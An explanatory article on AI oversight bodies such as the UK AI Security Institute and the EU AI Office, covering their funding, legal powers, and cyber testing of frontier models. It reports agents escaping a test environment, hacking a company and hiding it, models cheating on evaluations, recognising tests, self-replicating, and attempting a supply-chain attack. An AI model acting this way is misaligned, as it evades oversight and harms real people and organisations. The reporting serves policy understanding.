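# Oversight bodies for AI safety and risk in an age of large public investment in AI infrastructure

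## What these bodies are and the public spending around them

An oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) is an organisation that assesses the safety or risk of AI systems or holds their developers to account. Some are government laboratories that test systems and publish what they find. Others are regulators that can fine a company, state offices that collect reports of accidents, or private auditors. The first government institutes of this kind date from November 2023. Several of the governments that set them up have since put large sums into the chips, data centres and companies that AI depends on.

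On 24 October 2026, the UK announced new spending on both AI investment and AI oversight. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out what the Chancellor, John Healey, would put into the following week's Budget. The plan gave an additional £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, through which the state invests directly in British AI companies, and an additional £120 million to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new AI systems for dangerous capabilities. On the investment side, Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026) also lists £18 million for an academy of advanced chip design and £60 million for a scheme that buys research and development.

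Most of the package was for security. EconoTimes added the items up to £621 million, of which £415 million went to four programmes: AISI, a biosecurity initiative, a "cyber shield" and a centre that looks for software weaknesses in critical infrastructure (*UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026). By Budget day the total had passed £700 million. The additions included a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

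### Frontier models and public compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a question about chemistry, so its developer cannot foresee every use. The frontier moves as models improve, and each law defines it differently. One method is to count the arithmetic operations used in training. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, from the Takshashila Institution, records that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

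Public compute is computing capacity that a government pays for or owns. A government can buy the machine itself. A UK government plan to back chip firms, for example, sets aside £400 million to equip the country's AI supercomputer, including £150 million for inference chips, which run a finished model for its users. A government can also pay part of other people's computing bills, as India does by subsidising compute for priority uses. Or it can promise to cover a risk. Canada's November 2026 budget offered "backstops and offtake agreements" to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of compute, compared with the country's current AI data centre capacity of about 300 megawatts (Scott, 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*). An offtake agreement is a promise to buy a facility's output in advance. A backstop is a promise to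 cover the loss if some other buyer drops out.

Why would a government that pays for all this also pay people to look for faults in the technology? One reason is demand. Canadian adoption of AI stands at just over 12%, and the strategy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched in June aims for 60% by 2034, on the reasoning that people must have confidence in AI's safety before they will use it. Digital Watch, in *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*, reads the strategy as treating safety work as part of the infrastructure for adoption. (A government with that motive may also prefer reassuring findings, which is one source of the worry about independence.)

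The other reason is that hospitals, power grids and ministries run on software that AI can attack, sometimes without anyone intending it. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes one of several incidents in the summer of 2026. During an internal evaluation, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment and reached the internet. They hacked into Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to conceal what they had done. The UK government responded with plans for an "agentic AI incident response capability".

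### Six powers

Oversight bodies differ mostly in what they can do to a company that does not want to cooperate. Nearly all of their powers fall into six types, and few bodies hold more than three or four.

- See a model: AISI tests models before and after release, though it depends on voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and can lawfully refuse.
- Demand information: the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, can require a developer to supply documents on training and testing.
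- Set standards: part of AISI's work under the new £120 million is to develop technical standards for reducing risk.
- Verify claims: Canada plans a certification programme to help buyers recognise trustworthy AI products.
- Stop a release: the EU AI Office can restrict, recall or withdraw a model on "serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk".
- Penalise: the US Federal Trade Commission can seek up to $51,000 per violation from platforms that fail to take down flagged intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours.

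The account of the EU powers comes from *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, which a researcher at the Schwartz Reisman Institute wrote soon after Canada announced its institute. The piece suggests that Canada might go further and adopt pre-market approval, which would let the institute block the sale of a model that failed its tests.

A body can examine a model by agreement with its developer, and it can publish standards or certificates that companies follow because customers ask for them. Compelling documents, halting a release and imposing a fine all require statutory power, meaning power granted by legislation. The powers also depend on one another. A regulator that can withdraw a model but cannot examine it has little basis for acting. An institute that finds something alarming in a model but cannot halt its release has to persuade the developer or someone with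 more authority.

### Assessing risk and deciding what is acceptable

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put AI systems' success rate on its cybersecurity tasks at around 50%, up from under 9% in 2023, according to the blog hey.paris. A minister can learn from this assessment what the models can do. With more work on who might use them and how well potential victims can defend themselves, the assessment could become an estimate of likely harm.

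Whether a company may sell the model is a political judgement, which the score and the estimate cannot settle and more testing cannot replace. The skill that lets an attacker find a security flaw in a network also lets the network's owner find it first. Someone has to weigh the gain to one group against the loss to another, and perhaps against the growth that the government hoped for when it bought the chips. In a democracy, that decision usually falls to a legislature, or to a minister or regulator acting under a law that the legislature has passed.

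The EU legislature defined in general terms what was unacceptable, a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk, and left the AI Office to judge whether a given model meets that description. The Office therefore both assesses and decides, within the legislature's limits. AISI only assesses, so if its findings are alarming, the developer decides what to do next, or ministers do if they have a law to use.

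The line between assessing and deciding is not always clear. Researchers still disagree about what the risks from AI are and how likely they are, as Rough notes, and some hold that safety depends as much on where and how people use a system as on what the model can do. An institute that tests whether AI can help people make bioweapons, but not whether it gives biased medical diagnoses, has taken a view on which harms matter most. Setting a pass mark in a technical standard is also a decision, whoever writes the standard. The distinction is still useful for reading a mandate, because governments often announce a body that assesses in language that suggests it decides.

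### Legislatures and courts

An oversight body answers to legislatures and courts. Legislatures create it, or at least approve its funding, and can change its mandate or close it. Courts become involved when someone challenges the body's actions or when the body needs a judge to enforce its order. In a challenge, the court conducts a judicial review, which examines whether the body acted within its legal powers and followed a fair procedure. The court generally does not reconsider the merits of the decision.

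AISI is part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament can question ministers about AISI and vote on its funding, but courts have little to enforce because companies give it access voluntarily and break no law by declining. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models, but as of October 2026 the government had introduced no such bill. Ministers had also not used their power under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content.

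The US institute had a similar footing. It was created under a presidential order, so a new president could redirect it without asking Congress. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mission to promote American competitiveness. The blog hey.paris, which openly opposes the change, attributes it to the institute's footing, and that point holds whatever one thinks of the new mission. American courts have a further role because states pass their own AI laws. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws, partly on the grounds that federal law pre-empts, or displaces, them.

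### What governments invest and what they spend on oversight

Canada has the clearest figures for comparing public spending on AI with funding for its safety institute. Its April 2024 budget pledged C$2.4 billion for AI, and Law360 Canada reported in *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* that C$50 million of this would fund the institute over five years. Riehl (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* that the June 2026 strategy contains C$2.3 billion in spending, with another C$50 million for the institute and C$700 million more for a fund that helps companies pay for compute. Comparable figures are harder to find for other governments. A dash in the table marks a missing figure, not zero.

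| Jurisdiction and date | Public AI investment | Funding for the oversight body | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, October 2026 | £621 million in listed items, security included | Additional £120 million for AISI | EconoTimes; HM Treasury |
| Canada, April 2024 | C$2.4 billion | C$50 million over five years | Law360 Canada |
| Canada, June 2026 | C$2.3 billion | Further C$50 million | Riehl |
| Australia, November 2025 | — | A$29.9 million for a new institute | hey.paris |
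| EU, 2025 | — (plans for at least 15 "AI factories" and up to 5 larger "gigafactories") | — (EU AI Office) | Takshashila Institution |
| India, 2025 | — (compute subsidies, data centre incentives) | — (institute still in preparation) | Takshashila Institution |

The Canadian ratio for 2024 is 50 divided by 2,400, or about 2%. Spread evenly, the institute's share comes to C$10 million a year.

The 2% figure is a poor measure of how seriously Canada takes the risks. The cost of testing a frontier model presumably depends on the model, and hardly at all on how many data centres the testing country has built, so a government could double its investment and halve the ratio without weakening its institute. The ratio also leaves out powers such as a right to demand documents, which costs little to hold and may be worth more than a large laboratory that companies can turn away. And the ratio depends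 on which spending the government chose to announce together. AISI's £120 million is 19% of the UK's listed items, but this doesn't show that the UK is nine times as careful as Canada, because two-thirds of the UK list is security spending, whereas the Canadian total consists mainly of help for researchers and businesses.

Private money should also be counted separately. The UK's new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. These credits are an allowance to use the companies' products, and the Treasury does not pay for them. Private capital would also fund most of Canada's 500 megawatts, with the public bearing some of the risk, but the government had not settled the details by early November. Private investment can be much larger than public investment. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, in *Canada launches Canadian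 Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), put venture capital in the country's AI sector at more than C$8.6 billion in 2022 alone, over three times the 2024 budget pledge.

New announcements also tend to include old money. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* describes money the UK had committed to AI before October 2026, including some for AISI. The Sovereign AI Fund's extra £60 million adds to a £500 million scheme that draws some of its staff from AISI, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*. The £621 million announced on 24 October and the £700 million announced on 28 October are largely the same money, so a reader of both headlines could easily count it twice. Canada's second C$50 million appears to be new money, since Riehl lists it as a top-up, which would bring the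 institute's total to C$100 million.

### November 2023 to December 2026

- November 2023: the UK and the US announce the first AI safety institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK's starts with £100 million.
- May 2024: at a second summit, in Seoul, several countries and the EU commit to an international network of institutes. The EU AI Office takes shape in the same period.
- August 2024: the US institute signs agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before release.
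- November 2024: Canada launches its institute. Canadians also abbreviate its name to CAISI, the initials that the US body would take the following year.
- 2025: the UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US institute becomes CAISI. California passes SB 53, a transparency law for frontier models.
- November 2025: Australia announces an institute, to open in early 2026.
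- June 2026: Canada publishes its new strategy, which expands the institute's work on evaluating models.
- Summer 2026: AI agents take consequential actions that their operators did not intend, among them the intrusion at Hugging Face.
- October 2026: the UK adds £120 million to AISI's funding and creates the National Agentic Security Unit.
- November 2026: Canada's budget promises the 500 megawatts of compute. As December begins, the oldest of the institutes are three years old.

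## Testing institutes without legal powers

AISI, CAISI and the national institutes of Japan, Canada and Australia test AI systems, or work out how to test them, but have no authority over the companies that build them. Supporters accept this limit and still think a government should start with this kind of body.

### The case for an institute that cannot compel

The first argument is about expertise. The UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament passed laws to protect the children who worked in them, but the laws achieved little because "the state lacked the capability to enforce them". A factory inspectorate followed in 1833, with four inspectors. Narayan's lesson is that protecting people takes institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. A government that regulates frontier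 models before it employs anyone who understands them will probably write bad rules, or good ones that it cannot enforce. (The comparison only goes so far, since the inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill and punish its owner.)

Few people can test a frontier model, and AI companies pay them more than a civil service can. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) raises concerns about AISI's dependence on the companies' goodwill, but credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries. AISI can offer researchers access to unreleased models and a chance to publish. A regulator that spent most of its time checking paperwork would presumably find it harder to recruit them.

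The second argument is speed, since ministers could create AISI without waiting for Parliament. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, compared the early institutes in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. It found that the British body published its first progress report within 81 days, by which time it had hired researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. The EU AI Office, which has regulatory powers, still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit after 104 days. But its powers may not explain the delay, since CFG points out that the Office also grew out of existing EU institutions, with the bureaucracy this involves. Singapore built on an existing institution too, yet it had already tested a frontier model.

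The third argument is that companies will show an adviser what they would hide from a regulator. An engineer who reports a flaw to a regulator may be providing evidence for a fine, whereas one who reports it to AISI gets free help fixing it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer of March 2026, Narayan said that close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks". CFG likewise expected the EU AI Office to have trouble building trust with companies while enforcing the law against them.

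This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody outside the companies knows what they hold back from institutes or regulators. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the EU AI Office has legal guarantees of access that institutes elsewhere often lack. A regulator may therefore see more, even if companies like it less. The absence of penalties also doesn't fully explain why companies cooperate. Beaumont (2025), writing as AISI's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, attributed their cooperation to tests that are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". Some companies likewise told CFG that they worked with AISI because it did the best work, a reputation that a regulator could also earn.

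CFG supports these institutes because early rules may target the wrong risks when a technology is changing quickly and nobody is sure which risks matter most. It argues that a government should therefore gather information first and be ready to act fast once it knows more. By this reasoning, an institute without powers is an interim step, and the argument fails if the next step never comes. In November 2026, three years after AISI's founding, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises AISI's work and recommends adding the missing powers.

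### AISI's mandate, staff and research

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a "directorate", or division of a government department, and was not set up by an act of Parliament. It grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. For most of its existence it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. According to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office also became responsible for AI strategy and for the adoption of AI across the civil service.

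The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in mid-2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, before the October increase. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) called AISI's testing team the biggest in any government-backed AI body. AISI also has priority access to public compute programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, so some of the UK's spending on computing power supports testing as well as industry.

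Many of AISI's senior people came from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Leung gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

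Some research teams study misuse, asking how much a model would help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. A red team, which plays the attacker, tries to break the safeguards that companies build into their models. The AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though some took far more work than others. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other for certain malicious requests.

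Other teams ask whether a model behaves as its developer intended and whether people could keep control of one that did not. For example, they test models for the skills needed to copy themselves onto other machines, and success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI also studies how AI influences people, and published an experiment on AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants in the journal *Science*. It gives away much of its testing software, including Inspect, a toolkit that several other national institutes use.

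When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, it said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's access to models is voluntary, and it lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked companies to hold new models back.

### One test, from access to report

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too powerful for general release. AISI tested the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks and published the results the same month.

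Testing institutes without legal powers depend on agreements with developers for access to their models. The UK government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere, each of which includes a commitment to work with AISI. Such a memorandum records what the parties intend and is not normally legally binding. Access can be black-box, where testers send a model instructions and read its answers, or white-box, where they can examine its internal workings. A thorough evaluation may require white-box access.

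AISI tested whether Mythos Preview could find and exploit individual weaknesses, and whether it could combine these skills into a complete attack. The first part of the test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Solving a puzzle is much easier than attacking a company, which requires dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports AISI's estimate that this would take people 20 hours. According to a summary of AISI's post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos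 Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement came from the three complete runs.

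The test cannot show whether a company with a well-guarded network should worry, because the simulation had no active defenders and no security monitoring. AISI acknowledged this limitation, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* lists it among its key points. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) presents this as a gain in capability. It may be one, but with only ten attempts per version, the difference between three successes and six could easily arise by chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

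The AI Security Institute (AISI) has better evidence of a trend when it pools many tests. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. It reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it did not know whether they marked a new, faster trend.

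Test results also depend on how much computing power the tester lets the model use. AISI found that a higher limit changes the measured capability, and in July 2026 it warned that lower-budget tests may understate the risk. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A large budget can therefore improve oversight, whatever the institute's legal powers.

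The developer can use the findings to fix weaknesses and to decide how to release the model. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings also inform work with national security partners and other governments. The National Cyber Security Centre turns some of what AISI learns into advice for businesses, and the public can read about the findings in a blog post.

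AISI's warnings can also reach the top of government quickly. On 29 November 2026, its two directors told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed how uncertain they were (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. In the transcript published by the MP Byrne (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), Burnham credits AISI with helping to prompt the intervention.

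### When models interfere with the test

Tests of this kind are reliable only if the model attempts the task honestly, which models increasingly fail to do. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In an earlier experiment, an AI agent inside a closed test environment inferred which organisation was testing it and who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed some of AISI's recent research activity.

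*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats a model's ability to recognise tests as a difficulty for oversight in general. A law that forces disclosure is enough when a company keeps a simple algorithm secret, but a model that can recognise a test and change its behaviour can still mislead an overseer who has every document. Legal powers would not fix this, so on this point AISI is no worse placed than a regulator, and it may be better placed if it has more researchers working on detection.

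Testing can also cause harm. Between late July and late September 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It tightened the security of its test environment, and in October it published an analysis of why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). No UK law requires anyone to report such incidents, so AISI's disclosure was voluntary, as a company's would be.

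### The first wave and the institutes of 2026

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 study by the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined the institutes that the UK, the US and Japan had just set up. It found that all three were technical bodies inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Their work centred on safety evaluations, supported by research, standards and cooperation with others.

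IAPS also collected criticisms. Some analysts thought the institutes were too specialised and neglected either national competitiveness or fairness and bias. Others thought the institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, or feared that closeness to industry would affect their impartiality.

The US institute has changed most. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI and made it industry's main contact in government for testing AI systems. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also gained two tasks that have little to do with the safety of American models. It assesses foreign AI systems, including their possible use as a route for spying or sabotage, and represents the US against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American technology.

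In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that illustrates the new emphasis. It found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability, which is equally useful for judging the risk of attacks and for judging whether the US is ahead. CAISI's host, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes voluntary standards and does not enforce them. CAISI also began with much less money than AISI, with 2024/25 funding that CFG put at $10 million.

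Japan's institute is part of its Information-technology Promotion Agency. In 2024 CFG found that it worked mainly on how to design and carry out evaluations, while IAPS described its standards work as light-touch. Its guidance could help a company that wanted to test its own model well, but the institute could do little to make an unwilling company do so.

Canada's institute was not part of the first wave, and CFG left it out of the detailed comparison because the government had announced few of its plans. The institute began with two streams of work, one for independent researchers and one for government-directed projects. Its original budget of C$10 million a year would pay for few of the expensive tests that AISI recommends. Australia's institute is newer still. It tests models and advises existing regulators, which keep the power to act on its findings. In May 2026 it agreed to work with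 AISI on evaluation methods and share research findings.

All five institutes still lack regulatory powers, but their mandates have diverged. The UK has narrowed its institute's remit to security, while the US has widened its own to include competitiveness. These changes address the criticism that the first wave of institutes neglected national competitiveness, but critics concerned about fairness and bias now have less of what they wanted than they did in 2024.

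AISI is also doing more to shape developers' practices. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. It plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Without a law behind them, such standards are only advice, but a legislature could later adopt them.

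### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of institutes to share findings about models' capabilities and risks and to monitor safety incidents. The UK and US had already agreed to test models together. In November 2024 they published the results of their joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published those for OpenAI's o1.

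A wider joint exercise followed in July 2025. It developed ways of testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. Countries can make little use of each other's results if they ran different tests, so much of the network's value lies in agreeing on methods. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work.

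By December 2025 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont explained the change as a commitment to "rigorous, evidence‑driven approaches". The new name also dropped "safety", as the UK and US had done with their own institutes. Measurement is a more modest aim than safety, and governments that disagree about regulation can agree on it more easily.

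*AI Safety Institutes* lists three limits on sharing between members: test results may contain commercial or national security secrets, members have different legal mandates, and some lack the money or experts to test the latest models. For example, the EU AI Office can demand information from companies that AISI can only request. If the Office passed everything on, companies would have reason to assume that anything they told one member would reach all of them.

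### The UN panel and the call for mandatory testing

The UN has a scientific body with an even lighter mandate. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They write an annual report assessing existing research, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They do not test models, so they depend on others for evidence, but the panel can give a country without its own institute a reliable account of what scientists know. The panel reports to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) described this as the first dedicated meeting on the subject for all UN members.

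On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called in a joint statement for mandatory testing of AI models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also said that qualified outside experts should have enough access to judge the risks, and that governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

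Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore were among the signatories. The UK, the US and Japan, the three countries of the first wave, did not sign, and neither did China, France or India. The absence of the US and China matters most, because companies based there develop most of the leading models. An international body without them could set standards, but its members would have jurisdiction over few of the developers whose compliance it was meant to verify.

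The proposal for mandatory testing also goes further than anything the UK has offered. Under Prime Minister Burnham's four principles of 30 November, independent experts would check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the companies. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's presidency in 2027. For now he has only asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's testing to them and to other countries.

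## Regulators with powers to inspect, fine and stop

A developer can legally refuse Burnham's request for transparency and AISI's offer of testing. Supporters of a statutory regulator want to end that freedom. Such a regulator can demand documents, examine a model without its developer's consent, and impose fines. The strongest versions can also order a model off the market. The EU and South Korea have laws that grant some or all of these powers. Two parliamentary committees want new legislation in the UK, and in the US a former technology executive has worked out how an agency might operate.

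### The case for a power to say no

Under a voluntary system, developers largely decide what outsiders learn. Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gave the Prime Minister an example on 30 November, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as hiding a weakness from attackers, but readers can't judge those reasons without seeing what it removed. A regulator with a right to the full text could check the redactions without revealing the real secrets.

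Developers also make the final decision if they disagree with AISI that a model is too dangerous to release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that developers will withhold such a model, give access to new models before release or disclose incidents. It concludes that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

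This argument holds even if engineers understand models better than ministers do. A company weighs the risks of a release against its own revenue. Many of the people an accident would harm are neither its customers nor its shareholders, but they can vote a government out. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler likewise stresses that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. Competition makes this harder because a company that delays a release on its own gives its rivals a head start, whereas a rule binds them all. Burnham told MPs that some people in the industry had themselves said that intervention was needed.

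A statute can also restrain the government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that this happens when a government has no proper procedure. Officials alarmed by a model will intervene anyway, using whatever laws they have. A regulator's statute can specify what they must prove and how long they have to prove it. This may be the most persuasive argument for a regulator, since it should appeal to people who distrust governments as much as companies.

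### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate legal entity. Under Article 88 of the EU AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it entrusts the work to the Office. The Commission formally issues any orders and fines. Voters therefore control the Office only indirectly. They elect the European Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission but not the officials who judge a particular model.

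Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The Commission can also designate smaller models.

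Few other laws are as broad as the EU rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares them with frontier AI laws and bills in several US states, and finds that the EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws. The state bills define a catastrophe by high thresholds, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The EU rules also cover disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

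Suppose scientists suspect that a new model could help people make a biological weapon. Under Article 90, the Office's scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Office may then use its powers but doesn't have to. It can also act without an alert, for example after a complaint under Article 89 from a company that builds products on the model.

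The Office would probably begin by asking for information. Article 91 allows the Commission to require the developer's documentation, including its safety tests, and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf.

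If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and the Commission can demand access through the developer's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. AISI can get the same access only if the developer agrees.

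Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to comply with its legal duties, or to reduce the risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The only test the article sets for these last measures is the general condition that they be "necessary and appropriate", which leaves a developer much room to contest them. Before the Commission orders anything, the Office can open a "structured dialogue". If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

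A developer doesn't need the Office's approval to put a model on sale, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets or will meet the compute threshold. This can be well before release, so the Office can start asking questions early.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, because 3% would be only €3 million. The €15 million maximum applies to all developers with a turnover below €500 million, so the smaller the developer, the larger the share of its turnover it could be fined.

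The actual fine can be much lower because the Commission must keep it proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission can fine a developer that has intentionally or negligently breached its duties, given false or incomplete information, refused access to a model or ignored an order under Article 93. The developer can appeal the fine to the EU's courts.

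The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. By then, most of the large developers had signed a code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign, so it has to satisfy the Office by other means and now risks enforcement if it fails to. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

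In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments aimed mainly at other parts of the Act. The Commission sought to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also proposed extending the Office's role from models to some of the products that companies build on their own models.

Fines are likely to come slowly, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the developer can offer commitments along the way. The number of fines is therefore a poor measure of the Office's performance in its first year or two. A company that fixes a model after receiving a letter under Article 91 might never appear in any public decision. That would be a success for the Office, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from inaction.

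### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both promotes the country's AI industry and sets duties for it. The Act provides for public support of research, training data, AI data centres and industrial clusters. It also requires the Ministry of Science and ICT to draw up a national AI plan every three years.

The act provides for a national AI committee, chaired by the president, which decides strategy. It also provides for a policy centre and a safety institute that studies risks and evaluation methods, much as AISI does. The ministry, rather than any of these three bodies, enforces the law. It can investigate a company, demand material from it and order it to stop or correct a violation.

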